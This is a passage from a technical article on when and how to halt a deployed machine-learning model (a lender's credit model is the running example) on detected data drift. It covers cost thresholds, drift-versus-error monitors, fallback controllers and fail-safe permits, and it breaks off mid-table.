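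The lender can include this in C. If each false halt makes staff five percentage points more likely to override the next warranted halt, that adds 5% of $200,000, or $10,000, to the cost of a false halt and raises the break-even probability from 20% to 23%.

### The best run length

The break-even rule applies to a single alarm. To choose a threshold for years of daily checks, the lender needs the average cost per check, which is approximately

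F/A + r × D × ln(A)/K

F is the cost of a false halt and A is the average run length. Xie and colleagues note that a monitor that restarts after every false alarm raises false alarms at a rate of 1/A. False halts therefore cost F/A per check. Harmful changes begin at a rate of r per check, and each check of delay costs D. The rest is the CUSUM delay formula from the previous section, with the Kullback-Leibler divergence written as K because D now stands for a cost.

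A longer run length shrinks the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where its slope, −F/A² + rD/(KA), is zero, which gives

A = FK/(rD)

The table assumes that a false halt costs $50,000 and that a harmful change begins on one day in 500. A K of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of one standard deviation in a normally distributed statistic, and a K of 2 to a shift of two.

| Cost of a day's delay | K | Best run length | Delay | Daily cost of false halts | Daily cost of delay |
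|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.5 | 625 days | 13 days | $80 | $515 |
| $200,000 | 0.5 | 62.5 days | 8 days | $800 | $3,308 |
| $20,000 | 2 | 2,500 days | 4 days | $20 | $156 |

When delay costs ten times as much, the lender should accept ten times as many false halts, but it then detects the change only about five days sooner. Improving the drift statistic helps more than lowering the threshold. If a better statistic makes the same change stand out twice as clearly from the noise, the total cost falls from about $595 a day to $176.

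The delay formula is rough at these run lengths. Siegmund's approximation, used earlier, gives delays of about 10 and 5 days in the first two rows instead of 13 and 8. The rule also assumes that the lender restarts the monitor promptly after each false halt and keeps running it until a real change occurs. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) analyses this setting.

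A more serious assumption is that nobody else would notice the fault. If staff would find it within ten days anyway, the average loss without a switch is 1/500 × $20,000 × 10, or $400 a day. That is less than the $595 a day in the first row, so a switch this slow is worth having only for drift that people would take much longer to notice. The switch in the base-rate example was useful because it caught 90% of faults on the first day, which requires a much larger shift in the inputs.

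Most of the inputs are guesses. F is the easiest to estimate, because the lender can observe what a day with loan officers costs. D depends on which fault occurs, and K depends on the size of a shift that hasn't happened yet. The rate r is even harder to estimate. If the lender has seen one harmful drift in 500 days, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 90 days to one in 20,000, so the best run length could be anywhere between 112 days and almost 25,000.

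Moderate errors in the run length do little damage, though. In the first row, a run length half or twice the best one raises the total cost by less than 5%. Larger errors are more expensive when the run length is too short. A run length ten times too short raises the cost by 90%, compared with 19% for one ten times too long. A lender that is unsure should therefore lean towards fewer halts, provided that delay costs a steady amount per day rather than an accelerating one, and that no single bad day could ruin the company.

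### August 2007

When an investment fund halts a model, it has to sell, and selling at the wrong moment can cost more than the original problem. In the second week of August 2007, several successful hedge funds that used computer models to bet on some shares and against others suffered record losses.

Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007) simulates a simple strategy of the same kind. It bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and bet against the best ones, with $8 of positions for every $1 of capital. The strategy gained 2.01% on Monday, lost 4.64%, 11.33% and 11.43% on the next three days, and gained 23.67% on Friday. The table adds up those returns for a fund that closed all its positions on a given evening, ignoring trading costs.

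| Fund closes its positions | Result for the week |
|---|---|
| Tuesday | −2.6% |
| Wednesday | −14.0% |
| Thursday | −25.4% |
| Never | −1.7% |

Khandani and Lo think the trouble began when at least one large fund quickly sold its positions, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own positions, causing further losses. Khandani and Lo call these cuts "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) used transaction data to trace the selling back to July. They also found signs that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew capital from 8 August, just when the funds needed buyers. Khandani and Lo describe their explanations in both papers as tentative.

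The funds reacted to losses, not to input drift, so the episode doesn't test a drift-triggered switch. It does show that a fund can have strong evidence of a change and still not know whether stopping would cost less than continuing. *WARNING* (2010) calculates that, if returns followed a normal distribution, a three-day loss like the simulated one would happen once in 6.4 billion years, so it would have crossed any sensible threshold. But the cost of halting also depended on how many other funds were halting, which no single fund could see.

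Nobody could have known on Wednesday evening that prices would recover on Friday, and a fund that held on needed lenders willing to wait. Holding on is no safer than halting as a general policy. Sinclair (2025) argues in *Why You Can’t Tell if Your Strategy “Stopped Working” (Statistically Speaking)* that traders lose more by keeping a strategy that has stopped working than by dropping one that still works, because losses compound.

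Sinclair also shows how hard it is to tell from returns that a strategy has stopped working. In a simulation, a strategy earned 10% a year with 20% volatility for five years, then had zero expected profit for a month. By luck it still made 7.5% that month, and neither a t-test nor a KS test detected the change. The strategy's average daily profit before the change was only about 3% of the daily noise, so K is about 0.0005. With a run length of 625 trading days, the delay formula gives a detection delay of roughly 50 years. Sinclair recommends reducing exposure as confidence falls instead of waiting for a definite test result.

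### Actions that cannot be undone

The lender's halt is mostly reversible. An applicant who has to wait a few days can usually still get the loan, whereas money paid to the wrong borrower is hard to recover. Halting also gives the lender time to collect evidence while it can still approve or refuse the loan. A fund that halts by selling its positions can buy them back only at the new price, so it needs stronger evidence before halting.

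Whether a halt is safe can depend on when it happens. The landing range in Dario and colleagues' test covers distances from 3 to 0.08 nautical miles (about 150 metres) before the runway. A pilot has time to take over at three nautical miles, but at 150 metres an airliner is about two seconds from the runway, and a false halt could itself cause an accident.

The break-even probability falls as the harm from a single action grows, as in Elkan's example of card payments. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance plus the 2% profit it would have made on the payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the full amount, and refusing one gains it $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 23%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds 4%. Similarly, the lender could send large loans to an officer on weaker evidence of drift than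 it requires for small ones.

### Who sets the threshold

The break-even rule doesn't specify whose harms to count. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients weigh the harms of a treatment against those of the disease, so two patients with the same test result can rationally choose differently. A patient bears both kinds of harm. A lender's false halts mostly reduce its own revenue, but its bad loans also hurt borrowers.

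Suppose the monitor has just tripped and the probability of harmful drift is 15%. On the lender's own figures, the break-even probability is 20%, so the model should keep running. If the lender also counts $200,000 of harm to borrowers, the break-even probability drops to 11%, and the lender should halt the model. A sales manager whose bonus depends on this month's loans may see a large C and almost no H.

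The threshold should therefore be set by someone accountable for the consequences of both false and late halts. At the lender, this could be a risk committee that includes a person responsible for the treatment of borrowers. The model's developers can estimate false alarm rates and delays, but they have no special knowledge of how a bad loan affects a family, and a halt makes their work look bad.

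In August 2007, some funds had to cut their positions because they had exceeded limits set by the banks that lent to them. Those limits protected the banks, while the funds' investors bore the losses from selling. Khandani and Lo leave open whether the investors understood that risk.

The committee should fix the threshold before the model goes live, because during a halt everyone can see the queue of waiting applicants, but the defaults that the halt prevented would have taken up to a year to appear. The committee should also write down the estimates behind its choice, so that it can correct them at a scheduled review instead of during a halt. For example, if the first false halt costs $90,000 instead of $50,000, the best run length in the first row rises from 625 days to 1,125.

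## Telling harmful drift from harmless drift

The lender's break-even rule depends on the probability that a drift is harmful, but the size of the drift predicts that probability poorly. This is the main objection to halting a model on input drift. Many input shifts don't change the model's error, and some serious failures occur without any input shift.

### Drift without harm, harm without drift

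Suppose one of the lender's features records the second at which each application arrived, and the model ignores it. If a new server rounds times to the minute, the drift statistic for that column jumps even though the model's scores stay the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same point more generally. Shifting a feature of pure random noise changes the data distribution, but there is no reason to expect the model to perform worse.

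Harmless drift is also common in features that matter. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained models on four public datasets after removing most of the cases of one kind, such as those with a high value of one feature. They then gradually put those cases back into the live data, so each model received inputs that had been rare in its training data. Tests with access to the true errors found a rise in large errors in 41% of the 7,273 shifts and a rise in the average error in only 17%. Some of the other shifts may have done damage too small for the tests to confirm, but if a switch had halted the model at every shift, most of the halts would probably have been unnecessary.

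A higher limit on the drift statistic doesn't solve the problem, because a large shift can do less harm than a small one. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulate a model that sorts cases into two classes. In one set-up the classes lie far apart, and in the other they overlap. The table shows what happens in each when the mix of classes changes by 40 percentage points. (The figures follow from the definitions of the two set-ups.)

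| | Classes far apart | Classes overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first class | falls from 70% to 30% | rises from 25% to 65% |
| KS distance on the informative feature | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Model's error rate | rises from 2% to 3% | rises from 13% to 23% |

A KS limit of 0.3 would halt the model that still works and leave the failing one running.

Concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, is a harder problem for an input monitor because it can happen while the inputs stay the same. Prinster and colleagues imagine a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. If the hospital starts to admit more young adults, the model does no worse, because young adults' risk is low and easy to predict. If a new strain of microbe hits children especially hard, the model's predictions for children become wrong, although the patients' ages may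 be the same as before.

No statistic computed from the inputs alone can detect a change like that because, as with the model's scores, its distribution depends only on P(X):

P(halt | pure concept shift) = P(halt | no shift)

A pure concept shift changes how outcomes relate to inputs but leaves the distribution of inputs the same. A switch that monitors only inputs and halts falsely on one day in 1,000 will therefore still halt on one day in 1,000 during the shift, by chance. The same is true if it monitors embeddings, the model's confidence or its disagreements with other fixed models, because these are all computed from the inputs. In the last monitoring window of Solozobov's fraud experiment, relabelling frauds as legitimate cut the fraud rate from 3.4% to 0.2% without changing any feature. The label-free score was 0.294 with or without the relabelling, while the score based on true outcomes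 fell from 0.167 to 0.008.

A similar argument applies when the inputs do change. Suppose 30% of today's applicants come from a country the lender has never served. They may repay as the model predicts, or they may default three times as often. Today's inputs look the same either way, so a method without labels gives the same result in both cases and is wrong in one of them. Separating harmful from harmless drift without labels therefore requires an assumption about how the new cases behave.

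### Testing the error itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid such assumptions by monitoring the model's errors instead of its inputs. The user picks a loss, a number with a fixed maximum that measures how bad each prediction was. For the lender, it could be 1 when an approved customer defaults and 0 when the customer repays. The source risk is the average loss on the kind of data the lender used for validation, and the running risk is the average loss over every case since deployment. A shift counts as harmful if the running risk exceeds the source risk by more than a tolerance, ε.

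The lender can only estimate these risks from samples. It therefore computes an upper confidence bound U on the source risk once, and a lower confidence bound L on the running risk after each new outcome. The switch trips when

L > U + ε

L must be valid at every check simultaneously, and the betting methods described earlier make this possible. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The method assumes that cases are independent but makes no assumption about how the data shift.

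Suppose 5% of the lender's 20,000 validation loans defaulted. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula for sampling error, adds one percentage point, so U is 6%. A tolerance of two points then sets the limit at 8%. If 12% of loans default from the first day of deployment, even an ideal lower bound takes about 390 outcomes to exceed that limit.

In their main experiments, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained image classifiers on clean pictures and tested them on altered ones. For handwritten digits, they blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them within the frame, and tolerated a rise in error of up to ten percentage points. Over 50 runs, only moving the digits was consistently harmful, though to a person it looks like the mildest change. For small colour photographs, they added fog at three levels and used a model that outputs a set of possible labels for each picture. Only the thickest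 fog consistently raised the share of sets that missed the correct label by more than the tolerated five points.

The running risk responds slowly if the model did well for a long time first. If 5% of loans defaulted for 200 days and the rate then jumped to 12%, the running average would take another 150 days to reach 8%, and L would pass the limit later still. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a fresh test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test raises one. This gives a weaker guarantee, on the average run length instead of the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

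*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) compares the current risk with a fixed limit. Its monitor uses the same kind of bet as the self-employed applicants example in the section on thresholds, but bets on losses. It runs a separate bet for each possible setting of the model's decision rule. The lender could run one each for approving applicants with an estimated risk below 3%, 5% and 8%. If customers get riskier, the loosest rule would probably fail first, so the lender could tighten approvals before it had to stop completely. The false alarm guarantee covers each rule over time, but it doesn't cover picking the best-looking surviving rule every day.

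All of these tests need true outcomes, and the lender waits a year for them. It can shorten the wait by using an early outcome, such as a missed first payment. Suppose 1% of customers normally miss it, the limit is 2%, and the rate rises to 3%. An ideal test needs about 1,700 loans to detect this. At 700 loans a day, the switch would trip about a month after the change, because first payments fall due after 30 days. Solozobov warns that early outcomes may not represent later ones, and that forecasts based on them fail if the usual pattern of delays changes.

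### Estimating the error without labels

A monitor can also estimate the error from the model's own probabilities. If the model gives each of 100 approved applicants a 4% chance of default, the lender should expect four defaults. Solozobov describes the main open-source version, NannyML's confidence-based performance estimation. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that 4% of the applicants it gives a 4% risk default. In the one-feature example from the first section, the model learned default rates of 10% for self-employed and 4% for salaried applicants. The table shows how far off the estimate can be in that example, assuming that the lender approves everyone.

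| | Estimated default rate | True default rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: more self-employed applicants | 7.0% | 7.0% | none |
| Label shift: defaults double overall | 5.3% | 10.4% | 5.1 points |
| Concept shift: salaried defaults double | 5.2% | 8.4% | 3.2 points |

The estimate is exact under covariate shift, where a drift statistic alone might have caused a needless halt. It barely changes under concept shift, and Solozobov notes that it usually overstates the model's performance when an accurate figure matters most.

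Farran's monitor can test the calibration assumption once outcomes arrive. For each case, it computes where the true outcome fell within the model's predicted range, and raises an alarm if the pattern of these positions changes. A model that was always slightly overconfident doesn't trigger the alarm. Detection took much longer when the change affected only part of the input space.

Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict the first one's errors from the inputs. This can be easier than the original task. If the lender's model makes poor predictions for seasonal workers, the second model only has to identify seasonal workers. Its estimates can be rough, as long as it ranks most of the bad predictions above most of the good ones. They use labelled data to choose two cut-offs, one for what counts as a large true error and one for when to flag a case. The cut-offs are chosen so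 that at most 20% of the flags are wrong. After deployment, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases and raises an alarm when a lower bound on that share, corrected for wrong flags, rises above its old level.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrong flags do not become more common in live use. That assumption would fail if the lender attracted many customers whom the model seemed likely to misjudge but in fact judged correctly. The assumption also doesn't rule out the opposite problem, in which new cases look easy but the model gets them wrong.

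In the experiments on removed and restored cases, a shift counted as harmful if the same test with true errors would have raised an alarm. The error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors, but the monitor still detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

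In the harder test, Amoukou and colleagues used US census data from 2014 to train a model for each state to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. They then applied the models to other states and later years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, 1.9% of its alarms were false, and alarms came on average about 430 people after the shift began. Averaging the predicted errors instead caught only 1%. Any rise in error counted as harmful, however small, so missing about half of the harmful shifts is less serious than it sounds. Even so, the lack of an alarm is only weak evidence that the model is fine, though an alarm is a good reason to halt it.

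Tests based on disagreement check whether other plausible models would have made the same predictions. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) build one called D3M in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. They train a neural network whose last layer is a probability distribution over weights, so they can draw many slightly different versions of the model. For a batch of inputs, they compute how often each version disagrees with the average prediction and record the largest disagreement rate. They repeat this on many samples of held-out data to learn the normal range. In deployment, the monitor raises an alarm if the largest rate for a new batch is above, for example, 95% of the normal values. It doesn't need the original training data, which helps a hospital that can't keep patient records on every device.

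This approach assumes that the versions disagree more where the deployed model is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on heart disease data from several hospitals, tissue images with different staining, and hospital records for predicting death within 14 days, among other data. They report few false alarms under harmless shifts and detection rates competitive with those of earlier methods. But all the versions learned from the same data and share every layer except the last. If salaried customers start to default twice as often, the versions will all make the same mistake and the disagreement rate won't change. The 5% false alarm rate applies to a single check, so a switch that ran D3M every day would need a stricter limit.

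### Adding a few true labels

Even a small number of current labels removes the need to trust the error estimate. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let a second model supply artificial labels for most cases and use true labels to measure how far the artificial ones are off:

estimated risk = artificial risk on unlabelled cases + (true risk − artificial risk) on labelled cases

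Suppose the second model flags 6% of 1,500 recent loan decisions as wrong. Investigators check another 100 and find nine mistakes, while the second model flags five of the same 100. The estimated error rate is then 6% + (9% − 5%), or 10%. The correction removes the second model's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad that model is. A bad second model only makes the estimate noisier, and the method can use past data to give that model less weight. The monitor then applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's decision rule to the estimate.

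Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 artificial ones at each time step. The table shows when the true running risk passed the limit and when each monitor raised an alarm.

| Test | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | step 600 | step 800 | step 760 |
| Exam-style questions that get harder | step 280 | step 530 | step 500 |

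The artificial labels cut the delay by a modest 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. These gains came with a generous 25% limit on the chance of a false alarm. A monitor that used no true labels never raised an alarm during the photograph test. In the question test, a better second model helped more, bringing the average alarm forward from step 509 to step 450.

The method makes no assumption about the second model, but it requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current ones. The lender's repayment records are a year old and cover only approved customers, so they don't qualify. A bank that investigates a random sample of card payments each day could use the method unchanged.

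### WATCH

Prinster and colleagues' WATCH adapts to a mild covariate shift and raises an alarm only when the adaptation fails. It uses a conformal martingale like the one described earlier, with the model's prediction error as the strangeness score, so it needs the true outcome of each case. An ordinary martingale compares each new error with all the old errors equally. WATCH gives an old case with features x the weight

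w(x) = new density at x / old density at x

If young adults become twice as common among the patients, the monitor gives each young adult in the old data twice the weight, so it compares today's errors with those the model would have made earlier on the same mix of patients. A classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones estimates the weights as data arrive.

A second martingale monitors only the inputs. When it passes a threshold, WATCH starts reweighting. The two monitors together also suggest a cause.

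| Monitor on inputs | Weighted monitor on errors | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild covariate shift, and WATCH has adapted |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| Detects no change | Alarm | Concept shift |

If the inputs and their relation to the outcome change together, as they often do, WATCH may report an extreme covariate shift and miss the concept shift. The person investigating the halt should treat the diagnosis as a first guess.

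Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on real datasets with artificial shifts. In a survey of medical spending, they changed the mix of people after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The model gave a range for each person that was meant to contain the true value 90% of the time, and it still did after the change. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH narrowed the ranges and raised none. In another test, they brightened photographs. Only the ordinary martingale raised an alarm when the brightening was slight and more than half the pictures were unchanged. WATCH raised one when the brightening was severe and just 30% of the pictures were unchanged.

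Prinster and colleagues compared WATCH with Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitors on concept shift, averaging the number of cases between the change and the alarm over 200 runs. In the first two columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is capped at 1%, and in the next two, the average run length is set at 20,000 cases.

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% cap | Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1% cap | WATCH, run length | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length |
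|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was three to five times faster with the 1% cap, but when the run length was fixed, its advantage was much smaller, and on the bike data it had none. Most of the gap under the cap therefore seems to come from the long memory of Podkopaev and Ramdas's basic test, which their restarting version avoids. Restarting takes far more computation because the number of tests grows with every case. An ordinary martingale detected concept shift as quickly as WATCH, so the reweighting prevents needless alarms without adding delay.

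Prinster and colleagues later corrected an error in the theory, which they found when they used Claude Opus 5, an AI model, to review it. The false alarm guarantee requires the weighted p-values to be independent of each other, and the first four versions of the paper stated that they are, for any distribution of the data. The fifth version gives a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value has the right distribution by itself but the third depends on the second. The corrected theorem adds a condition: a new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order.

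The condition holds automatically under the hypothesis that the experiments test, because that hypothesis assumes cases are independent and only the mix of inputs shifts. The results therefore remain valid. The condition would fail for a lender whose applicants today resemble yesterday's more than last month's, as happens around payday.

### The case for keeping an input trigger

If true outcomes arrived within minutes, a risk monitor would make most input triggers unnecessary, but the lender's outcomes take much longer. On the night the partner website begins to send monthly incomes, an input trigger that monitors each partner separately can halt the model after at most 1,000 decisions. A monitor of missed first payments would take about a month, during which the model would make 30,000 decisions, and a monitor of defaults would take a year. Label-free error estimates are as quick as an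 input trigger, but they depend on assumptions that a data fault can easily violate.

Input triggers also cover cases where nobody can estimate the model's accuracy. Suppose the lender validated its model on 20,000 loans, of which 20 went to farmers, and one of those farmers defaulted. A 95% confidence interval for the default rate among farmers runs from 0.1% to 25%. This uncertainty hardly matters while farmers are one customer in 1,000. If a new partner raises their share of applications to 30%, the lender doesn't know whether its model works, and training an error predictor on the same 20 farmers won't help it find out. Podkopaev and Ramdas make the related point that the guarantees from reweighting old data to match new data become useless when the old data don't cover the new cases.

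Halting here doesn't require evidence that the drift is harmful. The lender let the model approve loans without review because it had tested the model on similar applicants, and that reason doesn't apply to farmers. The objection to input triggers is much stronger when the drift stays among well-tested cases, such as when the share of self-employed applicants rises from 20% to 30% and the validation data include 4,000 of them.

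### Combining the triggers

If the switch halted the model only when both the input trigger and the error trigger tripped, it would detect a pure concept shift only by luck. Halting when either one trips would bring back all the needless halts caused by harmless drift. A better design uses each trigger for the cases it handles well.

| What the monitors find | What the lender does |
|---|---|
| A plain data check fails, or many applications lie far from any validated case | Halts the model at once |
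| The inputs drift among well-validated cases | Checks a label-free error estimate, and halts if it also signals harm |
| Early or final outcomes get worse by more than the tolerance | Halts the model, even if the inputs look normal |

To apply the first row, the lender can measure how far each validation case lies from its nearest neighbours and record the distance that only 1% of them exceed. If more than, say, 10% of today's applications exceed that distance, the model is often working outside its training regime. This trigger doesn't react to a change in the mix of familiar applicants.

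In the second row, the error estimate serves as a second check after an input alarm. In the earlier example with a 1% daily false alarm rate, only 15% of input alarms were warranted, below the lender's break-even probability of 20%. Suppose an error estimate signals harm for 80% of harmful drifts and 20% of harmless ones. If it signals harm after an input alarm, the probability of harmful drift rises from 15% to 41%, which justifies a halt. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 4%, and the lender can keep the model running. The error estimate's rates are invented, and the lender would have to measure its own by replaying past drifts.

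The lender shouldn't ignore a drift when the two monitors disagree. Solozobov recommends more manual review, or faster checks of the true outcome for a sample of recent decisions. The lender could send 50 random applications a day to loan officers, who would verify incomes and debts with employers and banks. This wouldn't reveal who will default, but it would uncover a data fault within a day. If the lender lacks the staff for this, it should halt on weaker evidence.

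The third row is the only protection against pure concept shift, so the lender has to keep collecting outcomes even when no input monitor raises an alert. How often it needs to check them depends on how long it can tolerate a failing model. A lender that reviews missed payments once a quarter may miss a concept shift for three months, on top of the month it takes for the first payments to fall due.

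The rows' false-halt rates add up, so the rows also share one allowance for false halts. If the lender accepts one false halt in 1,000 days, it could set a run length of 2,000 days for the first row and 4,000 days for each of the other two.

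## Stopping safely and starting again

When a trigger halts a model, people or another system must take over its work. The lender's applications go to loan officers or an older scorecard. A trading firm can cancel its unfilled orders in seconds, but its existing positions keep gaining and losing money, and someone has to decide whether to hold them, hedge them or sell them gradually. A self-driving car on a motorway has to steer somewhere safe while it brakes, so it can't simply cut its motor.

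Each system therefore needs a designed end state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from vehicles. A car can come to rest in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so it flies in a safe circle, and a spacecraft can move to a safe orbit.

The halt must also come while the fallback can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't crashed yet but can no longer brake in time. A car with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) to stop, which is 75 metres at 30 metres per second and 6 metres per second squared. If the monitor takes two seconds to react, the car covers another 60 metres, so the switch has to trip at least 135 metres from the obstacle.

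The lender can't undo an approval once it has paid out the loan. If it pays out each loan only after that day's drift check has passed, a check at the close of business can still stop all of the day's approvals. Borrowers wait a few hours longer, but the delay prevents most of the harm from a sudden fault, such as the monthly incomes. It does little against slow drift, which passes many daily checks before the switch trips.

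### How much to stop

The lender has options short of switching the model off completely. The table compares four responses, with invented numbers for the officers' extra work.

| Response | When it fits | Applications sent to officers each day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse single inputs | A few applications resemble nothing in the validation data | 10 | Misses a changed mix of ordinary applicants |
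| Restrict the model to familiar cases | The drift affects one group, such as one partner's customers | 50 | Fails if the fault has spread further than the lender thinks |
| Switch to the older scorecard | The fault affects features that the scorecard doesn't use | 250 | The scorecard is less accurate |
| Halt all automatic decisions | The cause is unknown or affects most applications | 1,000 | Officers can't keep up |

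Refusing individual inputs works best when the software can report that it has no reliable answer. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that a component report an "unknown" or degraded status when its operating assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful result as fact.

Feldgoise and colleagues advise policymakers to choose the least disruptive intervention that will stop an incident, since broader ones cause more collateral damage. This is good advice once the lender knows where the fault is, but on the first evening it often won't know. The lender can reasonably start with a full halt and narrow it the next morning, because a day's queue is easier to clear than a day of bad loans is to undo. A system with a riskier fallback, such as one landing an aircraft, may need to start with a narrow intervention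 and broaden it later.

Feldgoise and colleagues also ask who controls the stop mechanism, how to contact them and how to verify that the intervention worked. Whoever controls it may be neither the model's developer nor its user. If the lender rents its model from a vendor, it needs a stop mechanism in its own loan system, because the vendor may not answer on a Friday night. To verify the halt, the lender can check that there are no automatic approvals after the switch trips.

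### Enough people for the work

If 1,000 applications arrive each day and officers can handle 300, a full halt adds 700 to the queue each day. The table shows what happens at other capacities if no applicants give up and officers take applications in order.

| Officers' daily capacity | Queue after 10 days | Wait for someone who applies on day 10 | Longest halt if the lender promises an answer within 5 days |
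|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8,000 | 40 days | 1.3 days |
| 300 | 7,000 | 23 days | 2.1 days |
| 600 | 4,000 | 7 days | 7.5 days |

With a arrivals a day, a capacity of c and a promised wait of W days, the last column is

longest halt = W × c/(a − c)

The lender therefore has about two days after a full halt to find the cause before it breaks its promise. If investigations usually take ten days, manual review alone is not a workable fallback.

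The older scorecard can close the gap by deciding the clearest cases. If it decides 70% of applications, officers receive 300 a day, which is as many as they can review. That leaves no room for a busy day, so the queue would still tend to grow. If it decides 75%, officers could review 50 more a day than they receive.

However, the scorecard must not have the same fault as the model. If it also uses the income field, the partner's monthly incomes will distort its scores as badly as they distort the model's. An old version of the same model is an even weaker fallback against drift, because it probably uses the same features and was trained on even older data. The lender needs to know which inputs each fallback uses so it can choose one that avoids the broken field.

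### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a standard design in control engineering for handing control to a simpler system. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that it was originally designed to test complex new controllers safely on critical machines. A high-performance but untrusted controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, safe controller as a backup, and a monitor switches control between them.

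Nesti and colleagues built a version in which a neural network balances a pole on a rotating arm. Every two milliseconds, the monitor computes an instability index from x, a list of the two angles and their speeds:

instability index = xᵀPx

The matrix P was chosen so that the simple controller should be able to bring the pole back upright when the index is below 1. When the index reaches 1, the simple controller takes over and keeps control until the index falls below 0.1, when the network resumes. In one trial, a strong push led the network to drive the pole towards instability. The monitor switched to the simple controller, which recovered the pole.

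The index measures whether the fallback can still rescue the machine. Where engineers can compute it, the index is a better trigger than drift, because a network may receive unfamiliar inputs while the pole is safely upright or familiar inputs while the pole is falling. Nesti and colleagues mention out-of-distribution detection as another possible trigger but leave it to future work. Their experiment supports using the index to switch between controllers but provides no evidence about drift triggers.

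The lender has no equivalent of the index, and it can't prove in advance that a tired loan officer will make safe decisions. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the fallback is safe. In one of its case studies, F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoid collisions even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands. The lender could apply the same idea by setting hard limits on every loan, whoever approves it, such as a maximum size relative to verified income.

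Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. The lender gets only part of this benefit. When it retrains the model, it can keep the same fallback and stop mechanism, but the monitor needs new reference data and perhaps new thresholds because the training regime has changed.

### When the monitor fails

In the pole experiment, the network runs under Linux in one isolated part of the computer. The monitor, the simple controller and the motor controls run in another. The network can only suggest a command, so it can crash or freeze without blocking the switch. The monitor also hands control to the simple controller if the network's latest output is too old.

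The lender can copy this arrangement by putting a gate between the model and the loan-approval software. The gate receives the model's scores and either passes them on or blocks them. If the stop command had to pass through the model's server, an overload there could disable the safeguard when the lender needed it.

A crashed monitor sends no alarms, so from the outside it looks the same as one that finds no drift. The gate should therefore require regular permission to keep using the model. After each successful daily check, the monitor issues a permit that lasts 26 hours. If the check fails, never runs or receives no data, the permit expires and applications go to the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues describe similar protections, including "heartbeat" signals, whose absence shows that a component has failed, and tests that incoming values lie within a reasonable range.

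This rule also causes false halts. If the monitoring job fails one night in 200, the lender will halt its model about twice a year, five times as often as a drift statistic with a run length of 1,000 days would cause a false halt. The two spare hours in the permit leave time for an automatic retry or a call to an engineer. If nine out of ten failures end within that time, the rate drops to one halt in 2,000 days.

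Halting isn't always the safe response to a broken monitor. The US Air Force's F-16s carry a system called Auto GCAS, which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a steep turn. Hobbs and colleagues list a requirement that it must not act if one of its supporting subsystems has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. A trained pilot is normally still flying if Auto GCAS doesn't act, but the lender has nobody checking the model if its monitor doesn't act.

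Auto GCAS also records data about every activation. The lender's log should hold the window of inputs, the drift statistic for each feature, the threshold, and the versions of the model, reference data and pipeline. It should also show when the switch tripped, when the last automatic approval was made and, later, who restarted the model and why. Without the stored inputs, investigators may be unable to reconstruct a fault that disappeared overnight.

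### Drift bands and hospital practice

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a graded scheme for medical models that shows how difficult it is to tie responses to drift scores. At each update, the software decides whether a hospital may deploy a newly trained model, and separately whether the model already in use is at risk. The drift score is the share of features whose distribution has changed significantly on a KS test with a Bonferroni correction.

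| Drift score | Response to drift alone |
|---|---|
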